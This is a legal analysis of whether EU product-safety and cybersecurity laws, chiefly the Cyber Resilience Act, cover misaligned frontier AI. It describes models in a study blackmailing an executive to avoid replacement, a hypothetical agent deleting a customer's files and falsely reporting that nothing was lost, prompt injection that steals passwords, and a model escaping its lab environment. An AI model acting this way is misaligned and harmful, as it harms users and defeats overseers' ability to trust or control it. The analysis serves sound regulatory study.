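# Applying general product-safety and cybersecurity law to frontier AI risks

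## What would general law have to do about a misaligned AI?

Product-safety and cybersecurity law requires companies to sell safe goods, keep software secure and, when something goes wrong, put it right or pay. Much of it is horizontal law, which applies to many kinds of product or organisation rather than to one technology. The European Union (EU)'s toy safety rules cover only toys, whereas its chemicals regulation covers substances in any product and its Cyber Resilience Act covers both baby monitors and phone apps. The European Commission's slide presentation *EU legal product safety framework and General Product Safety Regulation* classes the chemicals regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act as horizontal, separately from about 70 laws for particular kinds of product.

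Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. Companies sell this software, and people can get hurt or lose data when it fails, so many general laws may already apply to it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps the duties of companies that supply AI agents, which are systems that plan, use external tools and carry out long chains of actions with reduced human involvement. It finds that such a company can owe duties under several general laws at once, in addition to the AI Act, the EU's AI-specific statute.

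It is much less clear whether those general laws can deal with a misaligned AI, an advanced system that might pursue the wrong ends without being attacked or broken in the usual sense. Drafters wrote product law with faulty goods in mind and cybersecurity law with intruders in mind. The wording may also cover misalignment, but the only way to find out is to read each law against the same facts.

### How EU law treats a product

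Before 1985, EU lawmakers wrote technical detail into the legislation itself. Deli-Vidács (2024) describes in *The Blue Guide* how the "New Approach" of 1985 kept only essential requirements in the law and moved the detail into standards. In 2008, a package called the New Legislative Framework made the procedures more coherent. The Commission's handbook on these rules, also called the Blue Guide, is not binding, but ICAEW (2022), the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls it key to interpreting them.

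Under this method, a company that wants to sell a smart door lock starts with the essential requirements, which state a result and leave the means open. For example, the law requires the lock to keep out people who have no authority to open it, but does not specify which cipher to use. European standards bodies then write harmonised standards, which turn the result into technical specifications. These standards are voluntary, but a maker who follows them gets a legal presumption of conformity for the risks they cover. A maker who does not follow them has to show by other means that the product meets the requirement.

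The next step is conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. For many products, the manufacturer does this alone. For some riskier ones, an outside body takes part, and the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) lists smart door locks among the products that need a stricter procedure. The manufacturer then affixes the CE marking, which is its own statement that the product conforms, not a regulator's approval.

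Then the company places the lock on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. Most product law starts to apply at that moment. Afterwards, national market surveillance authorities inspect products on sale and can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall them.

Authorities inspect few products. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that they checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and that the Commission called market surveillance "insufficient" in its own annual report. The system therefore relies heavily on the maker's assessment before sale, which is only as good as the maker's understanding of what could go wrong. Standards are supposed to provide that understanding, but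 they are slow to arrive. In June 2026, EU negotiators agreed to let the Commission, as a last resort, write substitute specifications without first asking the standards bodies. This power lapses after 48 months.

The stress on first supply was a known weakness well before AI agents became a concern. Ashton recounts that an official evaluation in 2022 found that the framework concentrates on the moment when a product reaches the market, although a repaired or recycled product might need a new assessment later. The law partly addresses this by treating some changed products as new. Under the Blue Guide's test, as described by the law firm Cooley (2022), a product counts as new if someone has altered its performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee, the hazard has changed or the risk has grown, and someone supplies the product again. The test suits a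 rebuilt machine better than a product whose code stays the same while its behaviour shifts with the task, the tools and the material it has just read. Nannini and colleagues treat this "runtime behavioral drift" as one of the main difficulties that agents pose for compliance.

### Five laws and their dates

Five EU laws matter most. Some are regulations, which bind companies directly, and others are directives, which each member state must first turn into national law.

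The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software supplied on the EU market, together with the remote processing it depends on. Manufacturers must design these products securely and address vulnerabilities throughout a support period.

The NIS2 (Network and Information Systems) Directive governs organisations rather than products. It requires companies and public bodies in important sectors, including larger cloud providers, to manage the cybersecurity risks of their own operations.

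The EU's General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) requires consumer products to be safe and covers risks that no more specific EU law addresses. It replaced rules from 2001 that, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety and health agency, needed updating partly because of AI and connected devices.

The Market Surveillance Regulation sets the common procedures national authorities use to control products inside the EU and at its borders. It adds almost no safety standards of its own, and its procedures are used to enforce those in other laws.

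The new Product Liability Directive (PLD) makes companies liable to compensate natural persons for damage that defective products cause. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

| Law | What it protects | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The security of hardware and software products | 11 September 2026 for reporting duties; 11 December 2027 for most of the rest |
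| NIS2 Directive | The networks and systems of organisations in important sectors | 18 October 2024, through national laws |
| General Product Safety Regulation | The health and safety of consumers | 13 December 2024 |
| Market Surveillance Regulation | Buyers and users generally, through enforcement of product rules | July 2021 |
| Product Liability Directive | People whom defective products harm | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

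Dates matter more than usual because the law and the technology are both changing. The CRA's reporting duties are already in force, as the European Commission announced in *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), but its design requirements do not apply until the end of 2027. The PLD covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so an AI product first sold in November 2026 stays under the liability rules of 1985.

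### Misalignment, and why it is not a security flaw

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or uses methods that neither its developer nor its user intended, with no attacker involved. This can happen because developers train a model by rewarding results that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and those results can differ from what the developer wanted. For example, a model rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to write good programs, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests.

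Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment can cause it, but most misaligned behaviour does not. An agent that cheats on a test, for example, is still easy to switch off. The concern grows as a system becomes more capable and can do more before anyone checks on it.

Researchers have deliberately produced misaligned behaviour to study it. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put 16 models from several developers to work in a simulated company, with access to its email. In one scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some of the models blackmailed the executive, although nobody had told them to or had broken into the system. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the experiment shows that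 such conduct can occur but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

Nannini and colleagues take only part of this worry seriously. They include among the compliance problems of agents the risk that reinforcement learning (training by reward) produces systems that evade human oversight, but in a footnote they assign a system that changes its own goals without outside intervention to "the domain of science fiction". These views are compatible, but misalignment does not require a system that changes its own goals. An agent with an ordinary goal, such as finishing the job, can do a lot of damage if it picks a means that its user would have forbidden.

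A security flaw, by contrast, requires both a weakness and someone to exploit it. The EU's CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it in practice, and actively exploited if a malicious actor has already used it without the system owner's permission. An engineer can find the weakness and fix it. A misaligned agent may have no such weakness to fix. The problem is what it does with permissions that its user granted.

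Some remedies for attacks by hackers also work against misalignment, and this may be the best hope for general law. Nannini and colleagues stress privilege minimisation outside the model, where ordinary software limits what the agent can touch, so that nobody has to rely on the model's restraint. An agent that cannot delete a folder will not delete it, whether on an attacker's orders or on its own initiative. A rule written only against hackers could therefore also reduce harm from misalignment. But customers pay for agents that need wide permissions to be useful, and the rule would do nothing about those.

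### Three test cases

Whether "the law covers AI" can be judged only against specific facts, so this section applies the law to three cases. The first two involve a coding agent of the kind Nannini and colleagues describe, which takes a task in plain language, generates code, runs tests, debugs and commits the result to a shared repository.

In case A, an outsider attacks the agent through planted instructions, which security specialists call prompt injection. A company sells the agent in the EU, and a customer asks it to fix a bug. While looking for the cause, the agent opens a documentation page where the outsider has hidden instructions for any AI that reads them to collect the passwords stored in the project and send them to a certain address. The agent treats them as part of its own instructions and sends the passwords. Although the attack is written in English sentences, it otherwise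 looks much like the attacks that cybersecurity law has always dealt with, because it has a victim, a weakness and a culprit.

Case B involves the same agent and the same sort of customer, but no attacker. The customer asks the agent to get a failing project to run. The agent deletes some of the customer's files that were preventing the project from running, gets it to run, and reports that the task is complete and nothing was lost. The customer believes the report and discovers the loss a week later, when the backups are gone too. The false report causes a separate harm because it delays the discovery until the files can no longer be recovered. It also removes the usual way a user would notice that a product has failed.

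Case C involves no sale. A laboratory has built a new model and uses it only within its own organisation, which is called internal deployment. While working on a task set by staff, the model escapes the environment it runs in and gains access to other organisations' computers. Nobody at the laboratory asked for this, and the other organisations have never been its customers. The case has some precedent, since AI agents broke out of tests in 2026.

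Cases A and B differ only in the attacker, so if a law handles A but fails on B, the difficulty lies in how it treats the hazard itself. Case C also removes the sale, and the damage falls on strangers instead of the user. The strangers would see an ordinary intrusion, with unauthorised access in their logs and good reason to call the police, while the laboratory would see an experiment that escaped its control. How a law treats case C may depend heavily on which of the two organisations it addresses.

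### Four questions for each law

General law would have to cover the AI system in the first place. The European Union's CRA covers only products made available on the market, and a model that never leaves its developer is hard to describe that way. Even in cases A and B, someone has to decide what counts as the product. The firm that sells a coding agent has often built it on another firm's model, and the two firms can have different duties.

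A law that applies to a misaligned AI must also cover the hazard it poses. A statute can apply fully to a coding agent and still address only intruders, or only injury to consumers. Case B causes the most trouble here. Lawyers will disagree about it in good faith, because definitions written for one kind of danger are often broad enough to cover another.

The third question is whether the law can act before harm occurs. Design requirements and conformity assessment can in principle, but only if somebody knows how to test for the hazard in advance, and a developer who could reliably test for misalignment would already have solved a good part of the problem. Courts impose liability after the harm has occurred, so liability can prevent harm only if the prospect of paying compensation makes companies more careful.

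The last question is whether the law can make someone stop or pay. An authority may have the power to order a product off the market, and a court may award money to the person who lost the files. Neither is much use without a defendant within reach and evidence of what the system did, and in case B the agent's own account is false. Compensation is a tolerable remedy for lost files but close to worthless when people can no longer stop the system, so the more serious the misalignment, the more the third question matters and the less this one does.

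## Is a frontier AI model a product under the Cyber Resilience Act?

The CRA governs things that companies supply, and companies rarely supply a frontier model in the ordinary sense. Most people use one through a web page or an app while the model stays in a data centre. Whether the Act covers a model therefore depends mostly on how people access it, so the same model can be covered for some users and not others.

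The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies to products with digital elements, including the remote processing they depend on. Someone must supply the product on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and its intended or reasonably foreseeable use must include a data connection to a device or network. The Act does not apply if the product falls under an exclusion.

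Most of these conditions are easy to meet. Giving away a program can count as a commercial activity if, for example, the company sells other services through it or demands personal data for purposes other than security and compatibility. A free chatbot app from a company that sells subscriptions would qualify. For a data connection, the European Commission requires only that a source deliberately encode information that the destination can decode, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Any program that exchanges text with a server meets this requirement.

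The exclusions mostly cover products that have their own cybersecurity rules, such as medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment. The Act also excludes products that a company develops exclusively for national security or defence. A general-purpose coding agent is therefore still covered if a defence ministry buys the same version as everyone else, but a version that the developer builds only for the ministry is excluded.

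### Where the software runs

The main difficulty in applying the Act to AI is deciding what counts as a "product". In July 2025 DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, complained in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025) that manufacturers still did not know how far the Act applied to cloud services. The Commission answered on 27 July 2026 with guidance C(2026) 5252. Its annex has 84 pages, with 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts, according to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a guide by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK.

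The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidance's formal status is also slightly unclear. Orrick describes it as adopted in July, but according to cyberresilienceact.eu's unofficial guide, *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, the Commission has approved the content and will adopt the text once every language version is ready. National authorities will probably follow it either way.

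The Commission mainly distinguishes software that users run themselves from software that they only access. Software is a product only if it is supplied to users, by download, installation or similar means, so that they can operate it. Software that runs remotely is normally not a product, as Orrick explains. A downloaded app or browser extension is therefore a product, while a web application used only through a browser generally is not.

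The distinction follows from lawmakers' decision to leave cloud services to the NIS2 Directive and keep the CRA for products. The entries below show how it applies to the five usual ways of accessing a frontier model. The less certain entries could change, because the Commission may still issue guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act fit together.

| How people reach the model | Is the model within the CRA? |
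|---|---|
| Chatbot in a browser | No, unless the same model also serves an installed app |
| Installed app or coding agent that calls a cloud model | Yes, if the app's maker developed the model; if the maker rents it, usually only the app is |
| Bare programming interface | Probably not, though an official client library could bring it in |
| Downloadable weights | Probably, if the release is commercial |
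| Internal use only | No |

The browser chatbot is the clearest case of a service. But if the same company also offers a phone app that calls the same model on the same servers, the model may be part of the app, as explained below. The company would then have to secure the model to the Act's standard. This would also benefit people who use the browser version, although the company owes them no duty under the Act.

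A model for internal use falls outside the Act because its developer does not supply it to anyone. Lawmakers stated explicitly that software a public administration develops only for its own use is not "made available on the market". They did not say the same about private companies, but the general condition of supply leads to the same result. The Commission also excludes a manufacturer's internal systems, such as its personnel software and the pipelines that build and test its code. A laboratory's training cluster is similar to those pipelines, so it is probably excluded too.

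Some duties begin before the finished product goes on sale. The European Union lets companies release alpha and beta versions without a conformity assessment, but only after a risk assessment and for as long as testing requires. These versions must also meet the security requirements as far as possible. A laboratory that gives outsiders an installable "research preview" of an agent would have to meet these conditions, and would have trouble justifying a preview that lasted for years.

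### An installed agent and the model behind it

The coding agent in cases A and B is typically a small program on the customer's computer. It reads files, runs commands and sends text to a much larger model in a data centre. The model's output determines what the program does next. The program is clearly a product, but the model is part of that product only if it counts as remote data processing.

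SCHUTZWERK sets out three conditions from the guidance, all of which must hold:

- The processing happens at a distance from the product.
- Without it, the product could not perform one of its functions.
- The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or took responsibility for its design and development.

The first case is a laboratory that sells an agent built on its own model. The model runs in a data centre outside the customer's environment, so the processing happens at a distance. The test requires only that the product would lose one of its functions without the model, and the agent would lose almost all of them. The customer could write the code by hand, but a manual alternative does not automatically take a function out of the analysis. The laboratory also designed the model. The model is therefore part of the product, and the laboratory must include it in the product's cybersecurity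 risk assessment even though no customer receives a copy.

SCHUTZWERK notes that who operates the computers does not determine whether software counts as remote data processing, so a laboratory's model can qualify even when it runs on another company's cloud.

This is as far as the Act reaches into frontier AI. The duties cover the processing that the product needs, but not the laboratory's networks as a whole. The boundary is still unclear in places. Orrick lists the systems that distribute security updates among the internal systems that fall outside it, whereas SCHUTZWERK treats a manufacturer's over-the-air update service as part of the product. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains that the final guidance leaves cloud services exposed to overlapping duties under the CRA and NIS2.

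Now suppose a start-up sells the agent and rents the model from a laboratory. The agent still needs the model, which still runs remotely, but the start-up did not design it. The laboratory developed it for all its customers and on its own responsibility. Under the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, a cloud service of that kind falls outside the Act. The start-up's own server software, such as the code that chooses which tools the agent may use, would still count as remote data processing.

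A manufacturer that uses a rented model in its product probably still has to assess it. SCHUTZWERK's closest example is a generic storage service from another company, which the manufacturer has to assess like any other component, with care in proportion to the risk. The European Union suggests checking whether a component has a CE marking, whether it receives regular security updates and whether a public database lists vulnerabilities in it, or running further security tests. A model behind a programming interface will normally have no CE marking, because it is not a product. The manufacturer therefore has to rely mostly on testing, although it can neither inspect the model's parameters nor retrain it.

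So the Act treats two nearly identical agents differently. The company that trained the model is responsible for it in one case, while in the other the duty falls on a customer that knows far less about the model. The rule is meant to keep small app makers from having to answer for the design of every cloud service they use, but for frontier AI it leaves out the only company that could correct the model.

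Arrangements between these two are harder to classify. A start-up might pay the laboratory to train a private version of its model for the start-up's agent. The recitals include software developed "on behalf of" the manufacturer. That description would fit the extra training, but it fits the underlying model poorly because the laboratory had already built that model for general use. A company might also take an open-weight model, train it further and run it on its own servers. It would struggle to deny responsibility for its changes, but it did not design the original model.

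### The bare programming interface

Many software companies buy only access to a model. Their programs send text to the model over the internet and receive text back. Since the model's developer supplies no software for the customer to run, the model looks like a service, and the Commission's distinction puts it outside the Act.

However, developers of such models often publish client libraries, small packages of code that customers install and run on their side to make the requests easier to write. If a library's only purpose is to call the model, the model appears to meet the three conditions for remote data processing: it runs remotely, the library cannot work without it, and the same company made both. In a similar example from the European Union, a mobile app needs a programming interface that its manufacturer provides, and the service behind that interface is within the Act.

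Making the library free and open-source would not keep it outside the Act if the company gives it away in order to sell access to the model. On a literal reading, a package of a few thousand lines of code could therefore bring a frontier model under the Act. An authority might well resist that result and treat the library as merely a connector to a service. The Act's wording supports the literal reading, but the Commission's evident wish to keep remote services separate supports the other. A company could also avoid the Act by withdrawing the library, which would make its customers' work harder without improving safety.

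### Open weights

Users of an open-weight model download its trained parameters (the weights) and run them on their own systems, but it is unclear whether the weights are software. Article 3 of the Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of "computer code". Weights are long lists of numbers that another program reads and uses in its calculations, and no programmer wrote them as instructions.

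Model weights are arguably software under the Act. The definition of software covers machine code as well as source code, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so code need not be human-readable. Lawmakers also said they wanted technology-neutral requirements, and it would be odd to treat a program that follows written rules as software but not a network that does the same job. A strict reader could still conclude that weights are data, because the recitals mention "software and data" as if they were different things.

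In practice, the question of whether weights alone are a product may seldom arise, because developers usually release them with code that loads and runs them, and that package contains computer code on any definition. An authority could treat the package as the product and the weights as the part that gives it its function, which seems the better reading. It remains doubtful whether a file containing only weights would qualify.

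If the release is software, it gets lighter treatment under the Act when it is free and open-source. The developer must openly share the source code, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the software. Some open-weight licences do not grant all these rights because they forbid certain uses or require very large companies to ask for permission. A model released under such a licence would count as ordinary software, and a business that supplies ordinary software on the market has a manufacturer's full duties even if it charges nothing.

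It is also unclear what counts as the source code of a trained model. It could be the weights, since people modify them directly through further training, and then publishing them would be enough to pass the test. If the source code is instead whatever the developer needed to make the model, it would include the training code and perhaps the training data, and many models that their developers call open would fail.

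If a model does qualify, the next question is whether its free release is commercial. According to Orrick's summary of the Commission's position, open-source software that a company gives away is not on the market, even if users can buy support or training separately. It is on the market if the company charges for it, uses it to make money from other products or services, or demands personal data without a security or compatibility reason. Donations count only if they are in practice a price for the software.

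A laboratory might give away a model's weights under a fully open licence and sell access to the same model on its own servers. The Commission does not regard a "community version", a free edition that closely matches a paid one, as placed on the market, and the laboratory could argue that its download is similar. But the laboratory sells a service, and it may release the free weights to attract customers, which looks like using software to make money from something else. Whether the weights count as placed on the market would probably depend on evidence about the business, such as whether the release steers users towards the paid service. A university that publishes a model and sells nothing could argue much more easily that it has not placed the model on the market.

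A company that stays outside the manufacturer's duties may still be an open-source software steward, the Act's term for an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software that others will use commercially. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers and may not affix the CE marking. Hosting the files on a website does not by itself count as supplying them on the market.

A company that builds an open-weight model into its own paid product becomes the manufacturer of that product under the Act. It does not have to make the model comply separately, but it must ensure that the product as a whole, including the model, complies. It must also report any vulnerability it finds in the model to whoever maintains the model.

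### When a new version is a new product

Developers change models often, and under the CRA a changed product counts as new if the change is a "substantial modification". The legal definition, which Springlex's *Article 26 Guidance* reproduces, covers a change made after the product reaches the market that affects its compliance with the essential security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. Whoever makes such a change becomes the manufacturer under the Act, and the modified product needs a new conformity assessment before it is supplied.

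The size of a change does not determine whether it is a substantial modification. SCHUTZWERK gives the example of a small convenience feature, such as a persistent login, which can expose new credentials to theft. A security update that only reduces risk is generally not a substantial modification, however much code it changes. By analogy, retraining a model so that it more often ignores planted instructions should count as an ordinary security update. Giving a coding agent access to the user's email, by contrast, gives attackers a new way in and new data to steal.

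Replacing the model with a more capable one is a harder case. The app on the customer's computer may not change, but if the model is remote data processing, it is part of the product, so replacing it changes the product. A stronger model might resist attacks better but do more damage when one succeeds. The manufacturer has to work out whether the new model creates new attack scenarios or makes existing ones more likely or more harmful.

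A manufacturer might try to avoid this by announcing in its first risk assessment that it will replace the model every few months. Under the recitals, a manufacturer can rely on having foreseen an update that changes the product's purpose, but the recital on software updates does not clearly extend this to an update that raises the risk. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a modification is substantial if it alters the risk in a way that the manufacturer had not already considered. Even on that more generous reading, a general statement that the model will improve would hardly count as considering what the next model can do.

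The rule has a gap for the start-up that rents its model. If the rented model is not part of the start-up's product, the laboratory can replace the model without legally changing the product. The start-up must still keep its risk assessment up to date, so it has to consider the replacement, but it may learn of it late. In that case, the Act does not require the laboratory to assess the risks of either the original model or its replacement.

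The concept also does not cover the runtime drift that Nannini and colleagues describe, because nobody has changed the product. The manufacturer can deal with drift only by allowing for it in its risk assessment and in the tests it must keep running during the support period.

Substantial modification also matters for agents already on sale. Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are subject only to the reporting duties until someone substantially modifies them after that date. In its final guidance, the Commission added that only the modified part must then comply, as the Cybersecurity Coalition had asked. This limit makes sense for a program made of separate modules, but retraining can shift parameters throughout a network, and there may be no way to isolate the part that changed. A manufacturer that retrains its model in 2028 might therefore have to treat the entire model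 as modified.

### The test cases

The coding agent is a product in both case A and case B, whether or not an attacker is involved. If the seller developed the model behind the agent, the model is part of the product. If the seller rents the model, the seller must assess it as a component, and the model's developer has no manufacturer's duties for it. The Act addresses the deleted files in case B only if the deletion results from a cybersecurity risk.

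Case C falls outside the Act. The laboratory never supplied the model, and the model's escape into other organisations' computers is not a supply in the course of business. If the laboratory later sells an agent built on the same model, the Act will apply to that agent from when it is first supplied, and the laboratory will have to consider what it learned from the escape in its risk assessment. In the meantime, the Act does not help the organisations whose computers the model entered.

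## Does misaligned behaviour count as a cybersecurity risk?

Under the CRA, an agent that deletes files on its own initiative, as in case B, probably poses a "cybersecurity risk" but probably has no "vulnerability". This is because the CRA takes some of its definitions from older statutes, and these are broad and don't mention an attacker, while some of the definitions written for the CRA itself require one. The manufacturer's duties depend on which of the two terms applies.

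### From a threat to an exploited flaw

The CRA takes its definition of a cyber threat from the EU's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019), which covers "any potential circumstance, event or action" that could damage, disrupt or otherwise harm network and information systems, their users or other people. The definition doesn't require intent, so it can include a power cut or a command that an AI agent runs on its own initiative.

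The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) defines an "incident" as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of the services that network and information systems offer (Springlex, *Article 6 Definitions*). An agent that deletes a customer's files makes them unavailable, so on a plain reading case B is an incident.

The CRA's definitions build on these two. The text reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* defines a cybersecurity risk as the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident, which the manufacturer must express as a combination of the size of the loss and the likelihood of the incident. Because an incident does not require an attacker, a cybersecurity risk does not require one either.

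The basic definition of "vulnerability" requires only a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. It leaves open whether a mere circumstance, with no attacker involved, can exploit a weakness. Only the definitions of "exploitable" and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities expressly involve an attacker, and the latter also requires reliable evidence of exploitation.

| Term | Decisive words | Attacker needed? | Duty that depends on it |
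|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threat | "any potential circumstance, event or action" | No | None directly |
| Incident | "an event compromising" data or services | No | Reporting, if the incident is severe and affects the product's security |
| Cybersecurity risk | "loss or disruption caused by an incident" | No | Risk assessment and secure design |
| Vulnerability | "can be exploited by a cyber threat" | Disputed | Handling throughout the support period |
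| Exploitable vulnerability | "effectively used by an adversary" | Yes, a possible one | No sale with known ones |
| Actively exploited vulnerability | "a malicious actor has exploited it" | Yes, a real one | Reporting |

The definition of a cyber threat may change. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) proposes to repeal and replace the 2019 regulation, from which the CRA takes the term. Lawmakers could therefore alter the CRA's reach by rewording the definition in the new regulation, without amending the CRA.

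### The case for requiring an attacker

Security specialists usually separate security from safety. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) defines security as preventing system failures caused by adversaries' attacks, and safety as preventing failures from accidents, design flaws or any other cause. Under these definitions, case A is a security problem and case B is a safety problem.

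Nannini and colleagues read the CRA the same way. They accept that it covers AI agents sold as software, but argue that it can only require these agents to be secure, not harmless to people in normal operation. In their view, no EU product-safety law fills this gap for an agent that is neither high-risk under the AI Act nor part of a physical product.

The recitals give this reading good support. In recital 50, lawmakers described the Act as addressing cybersecurity risks "in a targeted manner" and left other safety risks to other laws. In recital 51, they told manufacturers of AI systems classed as high-risk under the AI Act to consider "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter" a system's "use, behaviour or performance". So when lawmakers thought about an AI system behaving wrongly, they pictured an outsider causing it, though the recital does not say that manufacturers may ignore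 every other cause.

A wider reading, under which any event that destroys data is a cybersecurity matter, would also cover ordinary bugs, such as one that corrupts a spreadsheet when the user saves it. Authorities set up to deal with insecure products would then end up supervising software quality in general. A court might well hesitate to conclude that lawmakers intended this without saying so.

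The verb "exploit" is also hard to apply to case B. Only the agent itself, or perhaps the files that stood in its way, could have exploited the agent's weakness, and it would be unnatural to say that either did.

Even the narrow reading covers many misaligned tendencies, because a vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it. Suppose an attacker learns that a coding agent removes whatever prevents it from finishing a task. The attacker could claim in a code comment that the access controls are causing the failure, and the agent might switch them off. The tendency that led to the deleted files in case B would then be a security weakness in the traditional sense, and the manufacturer would have to treat it as one even if no attacker had yet tried this. The narrow reading excludes only the tendencies that no outsider could exploit, and the harm that the others cause when no attacker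 is involved.

### The case for including misalignment

The broad reading starts from the contrast between the definitions. Lawmakers wrote "adversary" into one definition and "malicious actor" into another, but included no such term in the definitions of incidents or cybersecurity risks, which suggests that these do not require an attacker. The reporting rules also support this reading. A manufacturer giving early warning of a severe incident must state whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts, which would be unnecessary if every incident involved such acts.

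Article 13(2) requires manufacturers to prevent incidents and limit their impact, "including in relation to the health and safety of users". This clause adds to the harms that a manufacturer must consider, but not to the causes. If an agent wipes the settings of a home heating system in winter, the manufacturer must consider the danger to the people in the house as well as the lost data. If the same agent gives someone dangerous medical advice, no data or service is harmed, so there is no incident and the health clause does not apply.

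The strongest support for counting misaligned behaviour as a cybersecurity risk is in Annex I, the European Union's list of essential security requirements. It requires products to minimise the harm that "the products themselves" do to the availability of services provided by other devices or networks. The clause applies even when there is no attacker. It would cover an agent that repeats a failed request thousands of times a minute and brings down another company's website. But the clause protects only availability, so it would not cover an agent that quietly copied that company's customer list.

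Another requirement in Annex I fits case B better. Products must protect data, programs and configuration against any modification "not authorised by the user", and must report corruptions. This requirement also doesn't mention an attacker. The manufacturer would argue that the customer authorised the changes by giving the agent permission to edit files, and the customer would answer that this permission did not extend to destroying parts of the project. The customer has the better argument, at least if the agent never asked. But the clause would offer little protection if a single broad consent at installation authorised everything the agent did afterwards.

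At least one manufacturer has adopted a version of the broad reading. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos et al., 2026) describes how Clone Systems, a security company in Cyprus, prepared its product for the CRA. The product collects logs from customers' computers and uses a language model to choose how to respond to suspected attacks. The team checked each part of the product using three established methods for finding threats. None covered the possibility that the model might act unsafely on its own, so the team took that threat from a separate catalogue of AI controls.

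The team rated the risk of emergent behaviour as critical and assigned it to the Annex I clause on harm that products do to other services. To show that it had dealt with the risk, the team collected logs of the model's decisions, records of human approval, kill-switch test results and a plan for undoing the model's actions. This is roughly what one would want from the maker of an agent, but it is weak evidence of what the law requires, because the exercise covered one product and stopped before any outside audit. The established methods also missed the threat, which suggests that manufacturers who rely on ordinary security practice may overlook it.

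The broad reading seems right about risk assessment, since a manufacturer that ignored the chance of its agent wiping a customer's files would be hard to defend under the definition of cybersecurity risk. For vulnerabilities, the narrow reading seems better, because calling the agent's tendency a vulnerability when no outsider could use it stretches the meaning of "exploit" too far.

Either way, the Act covers a misaligned system only when the system compromises data or services, as a hacker might. In Anthropic's experiment, some models blackmailed an executive with emails they were allowed to read. Such a model does not compromise data or services until it carries out the threat.

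### What the manufacturer must do

From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must assess a product's cybersecurity risks and use the results when designing, producing and maintaining it. The assessment must cover the product's intended and foreseeable uses, its operating environment and the assets that need protection. Annex I lists thirteen properties that products should have where the assessment shows they are relevant. The manufacturer must record which ones apply and how the product achieves them, and give a reason for leaving any out.

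Several of these properties would help in case B. The product must protect data against unauthorised changes and, unless the user opts out, record relevant internal activity, including changes to data. It must also limit the effect of incidents and arrive with secure default settings. A manufacturer could meet these requirements with ordinary software placed between the model and the customer's files. The software would keep a copy of anything the agent deletes, ask the user before large deletions and show the user a list of changes taken from its own records. The agent could still claim that nothing was lost, but the customer could check that claim against a reliable record and restore the files.

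These measures are more useful than they look because none of them depends on understanding why the model misbehaves. However, they work less well on actions that software cannot recognise or cannot undo, such as sending an email.

Case A raises a different problem, because a product may not go on sale with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and a manufacturer that tests its agent honestly will probably find that planted instructions sometimes still work. A strict reading would keep the agent off the market. But the requirement applies only "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment", so the manufacturer can argue that an adversary could not effectively use a weakness if attacks on it rarely succeed and can do little when they do. An authority would then have to decide how rarely attacks must succeed, because the Act gives no figure.

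After the sale, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. It must test the product regularly, keep a list of its components, publish information about the flaws it fixes and provide security updates free of charge. Each update must stay available for at least ten years.

Five years is a long time to keep fixing a frontier model, but the Act lets a manufacturer fix only the latest version of its software if users of older versions can move to it for free and without extra costs for adjusting their systems. A consumer with a coding agent will hardly notice the change, but a business that has built and tested its procedures around one model might need to do a lot of work before relying on another, and could argue that the exception does not apply.

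### Remediating a tendency

Manufacturers must "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay". For ordinary software, this usually means an engineer finds the faulty lines of code, corrects them and sends out a patch. A model's tendency to follow planted instructions, or to remove whatever blocks its task, is not located in particular lines of code. Further training can make this behaviour rarer, but the developer can only estimate by how much, because tests cover a small sample of the situations where people use the model.

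Suppose an agent deletes something important without permission in one task out of 10,000, and the manufacturer retrains it to reduce this to one in 100,000. The product is now ten times safer in this respect, but if customers give it a million tasks a day, it will still make ten such deletions a day, down from a hundred.

"Remediate" can hardly mean "eliminate" here, because no manufacturer could then comply. Annex I requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", which suggests that a manufacturer has done enough when the remaining risk is acceptable. It could reduce the risk to that level by combining retraining with narrower permissions, confirmation requests and backups. If the risk is still too high, it should remove the feature. This interpretation is sensible, but it replaces a duty to fix the problem with a duty to argue about how much risk remains, which the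 manufacturer knows far more about than the authority does.

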